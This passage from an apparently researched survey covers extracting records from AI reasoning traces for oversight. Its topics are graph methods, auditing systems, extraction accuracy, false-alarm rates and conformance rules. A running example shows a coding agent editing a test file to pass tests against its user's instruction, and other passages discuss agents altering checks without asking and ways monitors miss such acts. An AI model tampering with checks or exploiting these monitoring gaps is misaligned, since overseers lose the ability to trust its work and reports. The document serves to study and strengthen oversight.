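This may inflate the system's scores, because someone who edits a finished graph is likely to accept any link that looks plausible. Missing links are easy to overlook, since finding one means comparing a node with everything before it. Lee and colleagues expect scores to be lower against annotations made from scratch. The two checks also used different traces, which may explain some of the gap. For an extractor that works without human help, 0.646 is the safer estimate for links, though it assumes perfect segmentation.

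### What the graphs show about errors and self-correction

Lee and colleagues used the graphs to test whether a model's comments on its own reasoning steps reflect whether those steps are correct. A language model judged the correctness of each step, and the researchers compared these judgments with the comments. In the traces of three reasoning models on mathematics and science, 78.1% of steps with a positive comment were judged correct, compared with 66.2% of steps with an uncertain comment and 45.6% of steps with a negative one.

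Phrases like "I'm not sure" therefore carry some information, but nearly half of the steps that the models criticised were right. The size of the effect depends on the annotator. When GPT-5.1 replaced the Gemini models as annotator of one model's mathematics traces, the share of steps with negative comments that were correct rose from 49.1% to 63.2%, while the share for positive comments hardly changed. The judge also made mistakes. Human reviewers checked 153 of the errors it flagged and found that 61% were clearly errors, 19% were errors to some extent and 20% were not errors.

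The models also often checked and corrected their work in the middle of a solution. They made about 19 of these local checks per trace, compared with about six checks of a complete answer. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original was right 64% of the time and the replacement 84% of the time. A database of claims from these traces would need to include the "attack" links. Without them, an overseer could mistake a statement the model withdrew a few sentences later for its final view.

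Most errors had no effect on the answer. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of erroneous steps didn't connect to any final answer, usually because the model had abandoned that line of work or corrected the mistake. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still right, and the remaining 14.4% led to a wrong answer. The 14.4% figure is an average over three models and two sets of questions, with each combination weighted equally. Weighting every error equally instead gives about 11%.

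An extractor that misses links will make errors look unconnected, which could have skewed this result. Lee and colleagues inspected 30 of the errors that appeared unused and found that a missing link explained only three. The result also varied between models. On the mathematics problems, 32.8% of the errors by GPT-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, led to a wrong answer, compared with 7.0% of those by DeepSeek-R1.

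These figures suggest that oversight should not rely on counting bad steps without tracing which later steps depend on them. A trace with ten errors may lead to a sound answer, and a trace may similarly contain a dishonest idea that the model never uses. An unused error in a calculation is harmless, but a plan to deceive may be worth knowing about even if the model drops it.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the edges ReasoningFlow draws between steps in the text match causal links in the model's computation. They used a measure called Thought Anchors, which blocks the model's access to one step and measures how much this changes the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a later step. Strong influence by this measure predicted ReasoningFlow's edges better than chance, but no better than linking each step to the ones just before it.

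Annotation errors explain only part of the mismatch. They accounted for seven of 30 very strong influences that had no matching edge. Noise in the causal measure may explain more, since the measure is sensitive to the distance between steps. The researchers also tested only two models, because larger ones didn't fit on their hardware. Still, the result matters for an overseer reading a relation such as "the user's instruction is the reason for the rejection". The relation describes how the text presents the decision, but the computation that produced the decision may have depended on something else.

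Reasoning models from different companies produced graphs with very similar mixtures of steps and links, even when the ordinary models they were based on did not, so an extractor designed for one reasoning model might work on another. But the mixtures differed more between tasks than between models, so an extractor tuned on mathematics could still do badly on coding agents' traces.

### Checking claims against a puzzle

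ReasoningFlow relies on a language model to judge whether a step is correct. Berdoz and colleagues at ETH Zurich avoid this in their claim graphs by using logic puzzles, where ordinary software can check many claims. Each node is a single claim, such as "there is a tent in row 2, column 3" in Tents, a puzzle about placing tents next to trees on a grid.

After the extraction and screening, software compares each claim about a placement with the known solution, and each claim about a clue with the puzzle. It skips claims about the half-finished grid, because checking them would require reconstructing the grid at that point in the trace. The skipped claims averaged less than 15% of all claims for every model and puzzle size. An assumption that the model later explicitly refutes doesn't count as an error.

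A second language model finds the links. For each claim, it receives the trace up to the point where the claim appears, along with all the earlier claims. It returns either one application of a rule that produces the claim or nothing, in which case the pipeline treats the claim as directly stated. If the rule needs a premise that the trace never mentions, the pipeline inserts a placeholder. Software can't check the links. The manual inspection found about three-quarters of them fully correct. Most of the faulty links lacked a premise, and invented connections were less common.

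The extraction is fairly stable. The researchers ran it three times on the same trace, compared the runs in pairs, and divided the number of claims found in both runs by the number found in either. The average was 0.98 for traces by one model, 0.89 for a second and 0.79 for a third. An overseer who counted claims in the third model's traces could therefore see the total change even if the traces stayed the same.

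Berdoz and colleagues use the graphs to measure how focused a model's reasoning is. Their formula for efficiency is

η = (log|*V*| − *H*) / (log|*V*| − log|*C**|).

Here |*V*| is the number of claims in the graph and |*C**| is the smallest number of claims needed to state the solution fully. *H* is an entropy that measures how widely the reasoning spreads over the graph. To calculate it, the researchers start with a fixed amount of weight and share it equally among the claims that don't depend on any others. Each claim then passes its weight along its outgoing links in equal parts. If *p* is a claim's share of all the weight that passes through the graph, *H* is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all the claims. If the weight spreads evenly over *n* claims, *H* = log *n*.

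Suppose a trace contains 16 claims, the solution needs 4, and the weight is as spread out as if it were divided evenly among 8. Then *H* = log 8 and

η = (log 16 − log 8) / (log 16 − log 4) = log 2 / log 4 = 0.5.

The efficiency would be 0 if the weight were spread evenly over all 16 claims, and 1 if it were only as spread out as an even split among 4.

The researchers calculated efficiency for 85 Tents puzzles solved by three open models. Efficiency had almost no correlation with trace length (−0.05) and a moderate one with the share of claims that were correct (0.37 in one analysis). In a small comparison of 10 failed traces with 35 successful ones, the failed traces were less than half as efficient, and their first error came earlier.

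However, the number of claims correlated more strongly with correctness (−0.67) than efficiency did. Berdoz and colleagues argue that this mostly reflects difficulty, since harder puzzles lead to larger graphs and more mistakes. η also depends heavily on what counts as a claim. In the repeated runs, it averaged between 0.82 and 0.95 when claims stating the final solution were included, and about 0.15 when they were left out.

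An overseer could use the method to check claims but could do little with its efficiency score, because a cheating model can be very focused. The billing agent's route to a passing test, for example, is shorter than the honest repair. A coding agent's claims can't be checked against a known solution, but software could check the statement that all 42 tests pass against the log of the test run. Berdoz and colleagues suggest extending their method to code, where tests could verify some of the claims, and to agents that use tools.

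### Structure without text

CoT2Graph, built by Banfi and colleagues, relies most heavily on structure. After the rule-based splitting described earlier, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labels the links and rates the strength of each from 0 to 10. In a check of 95 of the labels, all from just three traces, the model's label matched the majority label of three annotators 85.3% of the time. One of the annotators was an AI model.

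The pipeline then merges repeated steps and removes the text. It describes each remaining step with six numbers: its absolute and relative position in the trace, and four measures based on how many links enter and leave it. A graph neural network, a model that learns from connected data, receives these numbers along with the types and strengths of the links. It updates each step's description twice, using the steps that lead into it, then averages the results to predict whether the final answer is right.

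Banfi and colleagues trained and tested the network on answers to graduate-level science questions. They compared it with LCoT2Tree, which they ran again on the same traces, and with a simple predictor that used only the length of the trace:

| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
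| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The shape of a trace therefore helps predict whether the answer is right, but length alone provides much of the same information. Accuracy also doesn't show how well the network predicted the less common outcome. Its F1 scores for right and wrong answers averaged 62.0% on the first model's traces and only 51.5% on the third's, which is close to what guessing would achieve. On the first model's traces, giving every link the same type lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 66.1%, about the same as for length alone.

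Even a modest signal can help choose between answers. Banfi and colleagues had a model answer each of 600 exam questions five times. An answer picked at random was right 43.2% of the time, and the one CoT2Graph rated highest was right 54.5%. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 68.3%.

The network also recognised about two-thirds of the redundant steps, which only repeat earlier material, but just 7.9% of the hallucinated steps, which contain a false or unsupported statement. According to Banfi and colleagues, the rates differ because redundancy depends on how a step relates to other steps and so shows in the links, while a false statement can occupy the same position in the graph as a true one.

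Detecting misconduct from structure alone is likely to have the same problem. If the billing agent had gone back and edited billing.py instead of the test file, the trace would have had the same number of steps in the same order, and probably the same links. Without the text, a classifier could hardly have told tampering from an ordinary repair, because the difference is in the file name, which extraction would record as an argument. Structure might still help narrow a search, for example to traces in which an agent returns to a plan it had dropped, but someone would then have to read the plan.

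Adding text doesn't necessarily solve this. When Banfi and colleagues gave the network a numerical summary of each step's wording, its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 64.8%. They trained it on fewer than 450 graphs, so it may have learned accidental features of the wording. Explicit types and arguments might be easier to learn from, but the experiment didn't include them.

### From measuring traces to rewarding and auditing them

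Some researchers have used graphs in training. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to link each step of a trace to the earlier steps it continues. To keep the prompt short, they let the model choose only from the current line of reasoning and a few endpoints of other branches. Another language model then compared pairs of traces for the same question, judging both the overall organisation and the individual steps. The researchers used its judgments on about 103,000 pairs to train a smaller model that scores new traces directly.

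All of the traces in these pairs had correct final answers, so that the scores would reflect only the quality of the reasoning. Choosing between answers by score improved results by up to 19.3%, and using the score as an extra reward in training improved them by up to 3.9%. A dishonest trace could still score well if it were tidy and coherent. The reward also puts training pressure on the trace, which OpenAI advised against after a model in its own experiment learned to hide its intentions. Rewarding good organisation is much less direct than penalising a model for admitting to cheating, but it still encourages the model to write for a reader.

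*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a system for oversight. It is designed to let outsiders audit the reasoning of commercial models for errors and harmful content without seeing a whole trace, which competitors could use to copy the model. It divides a trace into five levels: goal, strategy, tactic, step and operation. A goal might be to fix the billing program, and an operation might be a single calculation. Links show which pieces belong to, depend on, confirm or contradict others.

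Each piece then goes to a suitable kind of auditor. Programs check arithmetic, language models check simpler reasoning, and people take the hardest parts. Several auditors vote on each piece, submitting encrypted votes that they reveal only after everyone has voted, so that nobody can copy. A piece passes if enough auditors approve it, and the trace passes if the approved pieces carry enough weight. A blockchain, a shared log that no single party can rewrite, stores the outcome, and auditors gain or lose money according to their votes.

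A majority vote can be more accurate than a single auditor. Suppose three honest auditors each judge a piece correctly 70% of the time. The chance that at least two are right is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. But this calculation, like the one Huang and colleagues use for their guarantees, assumes that the auditors make their mistakes independently. Language models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, in which case extra votes add little.

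TRUST's results are mixed. On 200 traces with known errors, it was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote among language models and 67.7% for the best single model. In a study with 15 doctoral students, it had an F1 of 0.89, against 0.77 for people working alone. When the system cut the traces at random or at fixed lengths instead of by level, F1 fell to 0.40, which suggests that how a trace is divided matters a great deal. However, this study used only ten school-level mathematics problems.

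Another test measured whether auditors favour their own model's reasoning. TRUST was right in 34.1% of cases and the best single model in 60.9%. Huang and colleagues point out that the single model was heavily biased, approving its own traces at a rate 44 points higher than another model's. That bias is a real drawback in an auditor, but an overseer would be unlikely to choose TRUST to avoid it, because TRUST was wrong in about two-thirds of cases.

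*TRUST* (Huang, Tan et al., 2026) describes a newer version that also covers groups of AI agents. It draws a graph of how the agents influence one another and traces a failure back to the agent that caused it. It identified the right cause in 70% of cases, compared with 54% to 63% for standard methods. Tracing an outcome to the agent responsible is closer to what oversight needs than scoring the quality of an argument.

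TRUST's protection of trade secrets could make some misconduct harder to find. An auditor who received only the sentence in which the billing agent updates "that file" would see an ordinary edit. If the user's instruction not to touch the tests went to a different auditor, both could approve their parts without noticing that the agent had broken a rule.

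## How accurate extraction is and how its errors add up

ReasoningFlow's best automatic links between steps had an F1 of only about 65%, and its labels don't cover files, tests or credentials. Nearly all the evidence on extracting entities, relations and events in the usual sense comes from other kinds of text, such as news, encyclopedia articles, legal documents and medical notes. Scores also depend on what counts as a match. If an annotator marked "conftest.py" and the extractor returns "the file conftest.py", the answer is wrong under exact matching but right under a more lenient rule.

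### Entities

Extractors generally do best on entities, but their scores vary widely. In *NER-D*, Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues (2026) collected 13 German datasets from nine domains, including politics, medicine and archaeology. They tested three open models of up to 12 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, all with instructions but no worked examples (zero-shot). Under exact matching, the models' average F1 scores ranged from 43% to 51%.

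The type of label affected scores more than the subject did. All four models scored between 79% and 86% on short sentences about Switzerland, where the labels included city, river and company. They scored between 15% and 18% on a set of public-service documents, where the labels included main actor, condition and deadline. These labels describe a phrase's role in a procedure, which can rarely be identified from the wording alone. Much of what an overseer would want to record, such as a restriction or a belief about being tested, is more like these roles than like a city or river.

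Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples, raised one model from 43% to 86% on Wikipedia biographies, but the best fine-tuned model reached only 37% on the public-service documents. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports a similar gap between trained and zero-shot models on medical text. Two small trained taggers scored about 84% with lenient matching, while two much larger models scored 27% and 30% zero-shot. After fine-tuning, every language model with at least 13 billion parameters beat both taggers.

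Good instructions can sometimes replace training. In *IntLawNER*, Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli (2026) labelled treaties, resolutions, court rules and other legal sources in 2,987 sentences from international bodies. They gave each language model a glossary and five examples chosen to show difficult distinctions. Under exact matching, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87% and GPT-5.5 scored 86%, compared with 85% for the best model trained for the task. The examples raised Claude's score on non-binding documents, one of the hardest types, from 18% to 71%.

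Claude had an advantage in this test because Opus 4.6 had also written the first draft of the labels. Human reviewers accepted 89.6% of the final labels unchanged from that draft. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was a near-perfect 0.964 between the draft and the final version, but it covers only items whose boundaries already matched. When Skura and colleagues also counted missed items and wrong boundaries, and weighted each type equally, the draft's F1 was 75%. An overseer who sees a high agreement figure for an extractor should therefore check whether it includes the items the extractor missed.

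### Relations across a document

The standard test for relations that span several sentences is DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia passages that average eight sentences and about 20 entities each. A prediction counts as correct if it has the right two entities and the right one of 96 relation types. *Relation as a Prior* (Pi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose answer of "country" was scored as an error because the annotators had "country of citizenship".

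*DOREMI* (Menotti, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) reports that a later review found DocRED's annotators had left out almost 65% of the true relations. A perfect extractor would have had 100% recall on the old labels but only about 35% precision, for an F1 of about 52%. Trained models scored higher, at about 61%, presumably because their training data had the same gaps, so they learned which facts the annotators tended to skip.

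The gap between trained and prompted models is large on Re-DocRED, the corrected version of DocRED. Pi and colleagues list F1 scores of about 78% for the best small trained models, 55% for their own fine-tuned language model and 22% for ChatGPT with a prompt. The ChatGPT result is old, but *GLiNER-Relex* (Stepanov, Lukashov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-5-mini also did badly on the original DocRED, scoring 19% against 31% for a small specialised model. Neither model had trained on DocRED. Their scores also depend on DocRED's incomplete labels, and both models had to find the entities themselves, whereas Pi and colleagues' model receives a list of them.

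The specialised model was also faster, taking 0.9 seconds per document of about 290 words on a single graphics chip, compared with 64 seconds for GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's service. An overseer with millions of traces might accept lower accuracy on some relations to gain that speed.

### Events and their arguments

*CMNIE* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows the most direct comparison between tasks because it scores entities, relations and events on the same text. It uses 13,000 passages of Chinese military news, averaging about 60 tokens, with at most one labelled event each. Ten annotators independently labelled 500 passages, and the first column of scores below gives the average F1 between pairs of them. All scores require exact matches.

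| Task | Two people | Best trained model | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity and its type | 87% | 72% | 47% |
| Event trigger and its type | 87% | 70% | 49% |
| Event argument and its role | 75% | 54% | 34% |
| Relation and its two entities | 73% | 50% | 24% |

The tasks that are hard for models are also hard for people. If two trained annotators agree on only 75% of arguments, some of a model's "errors" must be defensible readings. A trained model can still score above the human agreement rate, because experts settled disagreements before the labels were final, and the model can learn the experts' conventions better than any single annotator follows them.

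Much of the prompted models' disadvantage comes from getting the start or end of a phrase wrong. When Yu and colleagues accepted predictions with up to two extra tokens, DeepSeek-V3.1's F1 for triggers rose from 49% to 71%, about what the best trained model scored under exact matching. Its F1 for arguments rose only from 34% to 44%, so most of the argument errors were more serious than an extra token or two.

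Scores are lower still on more varied texts. *EAGER* (Adjali, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested event extraction on seven English datasets and averaged six scores for triggers and arguments. GPT-5.4 averaged 9.5% with a few worked examples, and the paper's own trained model averaged 30.8%. On one dataset about drug side effects, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4% while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 18.9%. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at understanding medical reports, so the scores probably also reflect how well each model followed the dataset's conventions.

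Systems also extract arguments poorly in other tests. In *Learning to Generate and Extract* (2026), the best system for finding arguments across a whole document had an F1 of only 32% to 47% on event types it had not been trained on. *SciEvent* (2025), a test on scientific texts, again found that a trained extractor beat every prompted model at exact argument matching.

None of these event tests includes a model newer than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released several stronger ones. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Jeonghoon Lee, 2026) tested newer models on an easier task. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read lists of up to 1,000 lines such as "X and Y swapped rooms" and extracted every swap correctly. A simple text pattern did just as well because every line had the same form.

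The same paper has a harder test that uses comments from software projects' issue trackers, which are closer to a coding agent's writing. A commenter might write "moving this to the next release" without naming the release. A small model trained on 61,666 such items identified the recorded change in 68.8% of 500 free-form comments, compared with 61.0% for guessing from how often each value occurred in the training projects. On 100 comments that stated the change explicitly, the model was right 92% of the time. An extractor's accuracy on reasoning traces may therefore depend heavily on how explicitly the monitored model writes.

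### Where the errors come from

Several causes of error recur across these tests. Researchers have rarely measured them in reasoning traces, so estimates of how much each would matter there are mostly inference.

Links across distant sentences are likely to be a bigger problem in traces than in DocRED's short Wikipedia passages, where about 40% of the facts already require information from more than one sentence. An agent might read a restriction on a file, work for thousands of words, and then break it in a sentence that mentions neither the restriction nor the file. The number of possible links also grows quickly with the number of entities. Twenty entities form 380 ordered pairs, and 200 form 39,800. Stepanov and colleagues give this as the reason their model finds more false relations in passages dense with entities.

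Unstated arguments could be easier or harder to extract from an agent's trace than from a news story. Li and colleagues note that an event's participants often appear far from its trigger, as pronouns or indirect descriptions. In a single agent's trace, "who" is usually easy to identify, but "what" is probably harder, because the model writes for itself and can leave out information it already has.

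Unclear boundaries should matter less for oversight than benchmark scores suggest. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed passages that language models had marked as errors or propaganda. The marks the researchers considered correct shared only 24% of their characters with human annotators' marks, or 51% under a looser measure. An overseer can still find the evidence if a source span starts a few words too early, and file names have clear boundaries. But a boundary error does harm if it cuts "not" from the start of a plan, or if later software links two names only when they match exactly.

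New domains are a serious problem because they have no large set of labelled traces to train on. Careful written guidelines for each type would help. When Adjali and colleagues removed the guidelines from one extractor's prompt, its average F1 fell from 16% to 6%. An overseer could write guidelines for "alteration of a check" in an afternoon, but collecting good examples of rare misconduct would take longer.

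Finally, extractors add items that aren't in the text or don't fit the schema. These were the most common error in the baseline version of Adjali and colleagues' model. Every reward they tried reduced extra arguments, by between 2,086 and 3,917, but also increased missing ones, by between 430 and 2,422. The problem would probably be worse with traces, because a long trace contains hundreds of harmless steps where an extractor can wrongly report an event.

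### How errors compound

A record is useful only if its parts are right together. Suppose an extractor finds 85% of events. For the events it finds, it recovers each of two necessary arguments 85% of the time and the correct status 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of a complete record is

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.55.

The extractor therefore misses or damages almost half of the records, although each step looks fairly accurate. If all four steps were 95% accurate, 81% of records would be extracted correctly, and if all four were 70% accurate, 24% would be. With the original figures, a search that needs only the event type and status would succeed 77% of the time, but it couldn't distinguish an edit to a test from an edit to a log.

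Models often mention the same act several times, which gives the extractor more chances to record it. If a trace contains three mentions and the extractor has an independent 55% chance of recording each one completely, the chance of at least one complete record is 1 − 0.45³, or about 91%. This calculation applies only if each mention would answer the question on its own. The billing agent refers to its edit of the test several times, but only once as something it has done, so a search for completed edits depends on the extractor recording that one mention.

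Errors are often not independent, and this affects the two calculations in opposite ways. If the extractor fails on every part of a few confusing sentences and gets everything else right, more than 55% of the records will be complete. But when an act is mentioned several times, the chance of catching it is lower than calculated, because the extractor may miss each mention for the same reason. For example, the agent may keep calling its edit "cleanup", or the schema may have no type for what it did.

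For example, suppose the extractor never recognises the act in 40% of traces but recovers 92% of its mentions in the rest. Its average recall per mention is 55%. With three mentions, the chance of catching at least one is only about 60%, instead of the 91% it would be if misses were independent. More mentions would hardly raise it.

One mistake can also cause others. In another of Jeonghoon Lee's experiments, software tracked the order of five items through 43,687 changes. One misreading, at change 278, left the recorded order wrong at every later position. Separate records are less vulnerable to this, because misreading one sentence doesn't affect a record from another part of the trace. But if an extractor wrongly takes "that file" to mean billing.py, it may repeat the mistake for every "it" that follows.

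### Rare misconduct and false alarms

When misconduct is rare, most results from a search of stored records are false alarms, as they are with a judge monitor. Suppose an overseer searches the records of a million traces, of which 100 contain a forbidden change to a test. With a recall of 55%, the search finds 55 of them. If 0.1% of the harmless traces also contain a matching record by mistake, the search returns about 1,000 of those too, so only about one result in 19 is correct.

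A false positive rate of 0.1% per trace is also hard to achieve. Traces in ReasoningFlow's collection average about 200 steps, and at that length the extractor would have to produce no more than about one false matching record per 200,000 steps.

The overseer can have a person or another model check the results, or can narrow the search. A narrower query might return only traces that also contain an earlier "restriction noticed" record about the same test. The table below shows what each method would do under some invented but plausible assumptions:

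| Method | Real cases found | False alarms | Share of results that are right | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 55 | 1,000 | 5% | 45 |
| Add a check that keeps 90% of real cases and 5% of false alarms | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| Add a check that keeps 90% of real cases and two-thirds of false alarms | 50 | 667 | 7% | 50 |
| Narrow the query, keeping 60% of real cases and 2% of false alarms | 33 | 20 | 62% | 67 |

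The weaker of the two checks represents a checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the extractor, which is a realistic worry when both are language models. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two models grading answers to riddles shared about two-thirds of their errors. The overlap could be quite different for reasoning traces, so an overseer should measure it before relying on a second model.

Narrowing the query removes the most false alarms in this example, but it also loses 22 of the 55 real cases. Some agents never mention the restriction, and the extractor will miss some of the mentions. None of these methods can recover the 45 cases that the original search missed.

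An extractor can also keep only the records it is confident about. With a strict threshold, Lee's issue-tracker model gave an answer for 22 of the 500 free-form comments, and all 22 answers were right. That might suit an overseer looking for a few solid examples, but it would miss most cases. A high-confidence reading can still be wrong. In the same paper's tests with the order of five items, one misreading had a confidence score of 261, well above the threshold of 188 for accepting a reading as certain.

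### Counting trends and accusing a single run

Some errors cancel out in a total. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) compares human and automated reviews of timelines that a language model extracted from psychiatric notes. The human reviewers counted 608 errors in dates and times and the automated reviewer counted 602, but the two reviews often flagged different items. For one kind of error, the automated reviewer missed 169 of the 175 cases that the human reviewers found, and it flagged other items that the human reviewers had accepted.

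Such an extractor could be good enough to track how common something is, provided that its error rates stay stable. Suppose that, out of a million traces, the number in which a model alters a check rises from 100,000 to 200,000. With a recall of 55% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the extractor's count rises from about 56,000 to 111,000. Both counts are only a little over half the true number, but they correctly show that it roughly doubled.

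This fails for rare events. If the number of bad traces doubles from 100 to 200, the extractor's count rises only from about 1,055 to 1,110, a 5% increase that is easy to mistake for noise. It also fails if the monitored model's style changes. If a new model writes more tersely, the extractor's recall could drop, and the count would fall even though the behaviour was just as common.

Accusing a particular model run of cheating requires much more accuracy than estimating a total. One wrong status can make a rejected idea look like something the model did, and an accurate total doesn't help the engineer who has to decide about that run. A record should therefore be a reason to read the trace and the log of actions, but should not by itself lead to a penalty or shutdown.

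An overseer can correct a total by checking a random sample of traces by hand. If the extractor finds an altered check in 20,000 of a million traces, for example, the sample has to include some of the other 980,000, because checking only flagged traces would reveal the false alarms but not the misses.

1. Reviewers read 400 of the flagged traces and find that 320 of them, or 80%, really contain one. This suggests about 16,000 real cases among the 20,000.
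2. They read 1,000 of the other 980,000 traces and find 10 cases that the extractor missed, or 1%. This suggests about 9,800 more.
3. The corrected total is 25,800.

The margin of error is roughly ±6,000 at the 95% confidence level. Nearly all of it comes from the unflagged traces, where one extra case in the sample would add 980 to the estimate. Reading more unflagged traces would therefore reduce the margin most.

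Estimating an error rate can take just a few hundred checks when errors aren't too rare. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested sampling methods on 301,353 labelled words of news, of which 1.20% had the wrong label. Two of the methods grouped the words by their existing labels and sampled from those groups. They needed medians of 281 and 293 checks to estimate the error rate to the chosen precision.

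The reviewers' own mistakes limit how accurate the correction can be. *LLMs as Span Annotators* also reports that, in a review of 108 marks made by human annotators, only 45% were correct. That task was more subjective than deciding whether an agent changed a test, but the result is still a good reason to have two people read each trace in the sample.

Sampling is least useful for the rarest misconduct. In the search that missed 45 bad traces in a million, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged traces would have less than a 5% chance of including any of them. If reviewers found none in the sample, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the extractor had missed no more than about 3,000. They could do better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as among traces that mention a restriction on changing tests, and then weighting the results to match the full collection.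 They could also plant traces with known misconduct and count how many the extractor finds, but this measures recall only for the kinds of misconduct that someone thought to plant.

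## Searching, checking and keeping the records

A search for completed changes to tests returns both agents that asked their users first and agents that didn't. Separating them requires a rule about the order of events. Each record has a status and a position in the trace, so ordinary software can apply such a rule to millions of stored traces without calling a language model again.

### Rules about order and status

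Suppose a developer sets this rule: after planning a change to a check, an agent must ask for permission before making the change. The illustrative schema used for the billing trace has no type for requests, so under it every planned and completed change would break the rule. With that type added, an extractor might produce these records from another invented trace:

| Step | Type | What it concerns | Status |
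|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Alteration of a check | Time limit in test_upload | Planned |
| 15 | Request for permission | Time limit in test_upload | Done |
| 19 | Alteration of a check | Time limit in test_upload | Done |
| 27 | Alteration of a check | Access log | Considered |
| 31 | Alteration of a check | Error alert in monitor.yaml | Planned |
| 40 | Alteration of a check | Error alert in monitor.yaml | Done |
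| 44 | Request for permission | Error alert in monitor.yaml | Done |

The software groups the records by the check they concern and reads each group in order. The records for the time limit pass because the agent made its request at step 15, after planning the change and before making it. The records for the access log also pass, because the agent never planned to alter it. The records for the error alert fail because the agent made its request at step 44, four steps after making the change.

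In temporal logic, a notation for statements about order, the rule for every check *x* is

G(plan(*x*) → (¬done(*x*) W ask(*x*))).

G means "at every point in the trace", and "A W B" means that A holds until B happens, or throughout if B never happens. Writing the rule this way exposes a flaw. Models repeat themselves, and if the agent had restated its plan at step 17, after asking, the formula would require a second request before step 19. A simpler rule, ¬done(*x*) W ask(*x*), avoids this because it requires only one request before the change. Neither version checks that the user said yes, so an agent that asks and carries on without waiting passes both.

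The choice of rule also affects how much damage extraction errors do. Suppose the extractor records each event completely 55% of the time, with independent errors. The original rule catches a violation only if the records include both the plan and the change, which happens about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55). The simpler rule needs only the change, so it catches 55%. But it also flags more innocent agents. If an agent planned the change, asked the user and then made it, the simpler rule wrongly flags the agent whenever the extractor records the change but misses the request. That happens about 25% of the time (0.55 × 0.45), compared with 14% under the original rule. A request to the user normally leaves a message outside the trace, so an overseer should check for that message before accusing the agent.

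### Conformance checking

Companies have long run similar checks on manufacturing and medical treatment. The technique, called conformance checking, comes from process mining, the analysis of procedures from the logs they leave. It compares an event log of what happened with a process model of what should have happened (*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, 2025). The output is a list of violations and a fitness score, which measures how closely a single trace or a whole log follows the model.

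Rule-based techniques check the log against individual rules like the one above. Token replay moves markers through a diagram of the procedure and counts the moves that the diagram doesn't allow. Alignment finds the smallest set of insertions and deletions that would turn the log into a permitted sequence. If the procedure is "plan, ask, change" and the log contains only "plan, change", the alignment inserts one missing step.

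*Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) defines a run as conforming if its log contains every required operation and no forbidden one. This definition assumes that the log accurately reflects what the system did. A log of tool calls is usually close to accurate, but records extracted from a reasoning trace reflect what the model wrote about its actions, and they also include the extractor's mistakes.

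*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adapts conformance checking to AI agents, but applies it to tool calls rather than reasoning text. The software stores each call's name, arguments, result and position, and tests the calls against rules such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. If three rules have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and the agent breaks only the second, it scores 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67.

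In one study, seven open-weight models were tested on twelve kinds of task that involved calling simple arithmetic tools in a prescribed pattern. The models mostly chose the right tools but often called them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the rules better, with a compliance score of 0.87, but gave the right answer in only 43% of runs. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent followed the procedure. Some of the violations were probably harmless, since models appear to have made several calls at once where the rules required one at a time.

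Software can also enforce rules while an agent is working. In one setting, it blocked any call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. This raised compliance for five of the seven models and lowered it slightly for the other two. A harsher setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and three models complied less under it than with no enforcement. Neither method works for a rule that something must *eventually* happen, because the agent can't break such a rule until the run ends. The permission rule is easier to enforce because an agent breaks it as soon as it makes the change.

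Writing the rules may be the main obstacle outside a laboratory. Elkoussy and Perez generated theirs from a model solution to each task. In real use, experts would have to write them by hand, and the study didn't examine what happens when a rule is wrong. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) avoids some of this work by learning from past runs which steps directly follow which. This takes milliseconds, and the paper suggests using the result for safety auditing. But a model learned this way describes what agents usually do, so if most of them change tests without asking, it will include that as normal procedure.

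### Comparing the trace with the action log

An action log lists an agent's tool calls with their arguments and results. Since it is already structured, software can rewrite its entries in the same form as the records. A call that writes to a test file, for example, becomes an "alteration of a check" with the status "done". The software then looks for pairs with the same type, the same file and nearby positions. For any one act, there are four possible outcomes:

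| Outcome | Example | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Said and done | The agent writes that it changed a test, and the log contains the edit | The trace is accurate on this point |
| Said and not done | The agent writes that all tests pass, but the log contains no test run | A false claim, a misread sentence or a gap in the log |
| Done and not said | The log contains an edit to a test that no record mentions | Routine work, a missed record or concealment |
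| Neither | No record and no log entry | Nothing happened, or it happened where nobody was logging |

Matching is harder than it looks in the table. A command may have run and failed, so the software has to read the result as well as the call. An agent can also run a script that changes a dozen files without naming any of them in the command. Comparing copies of the files from before and after each command would catch these changes.

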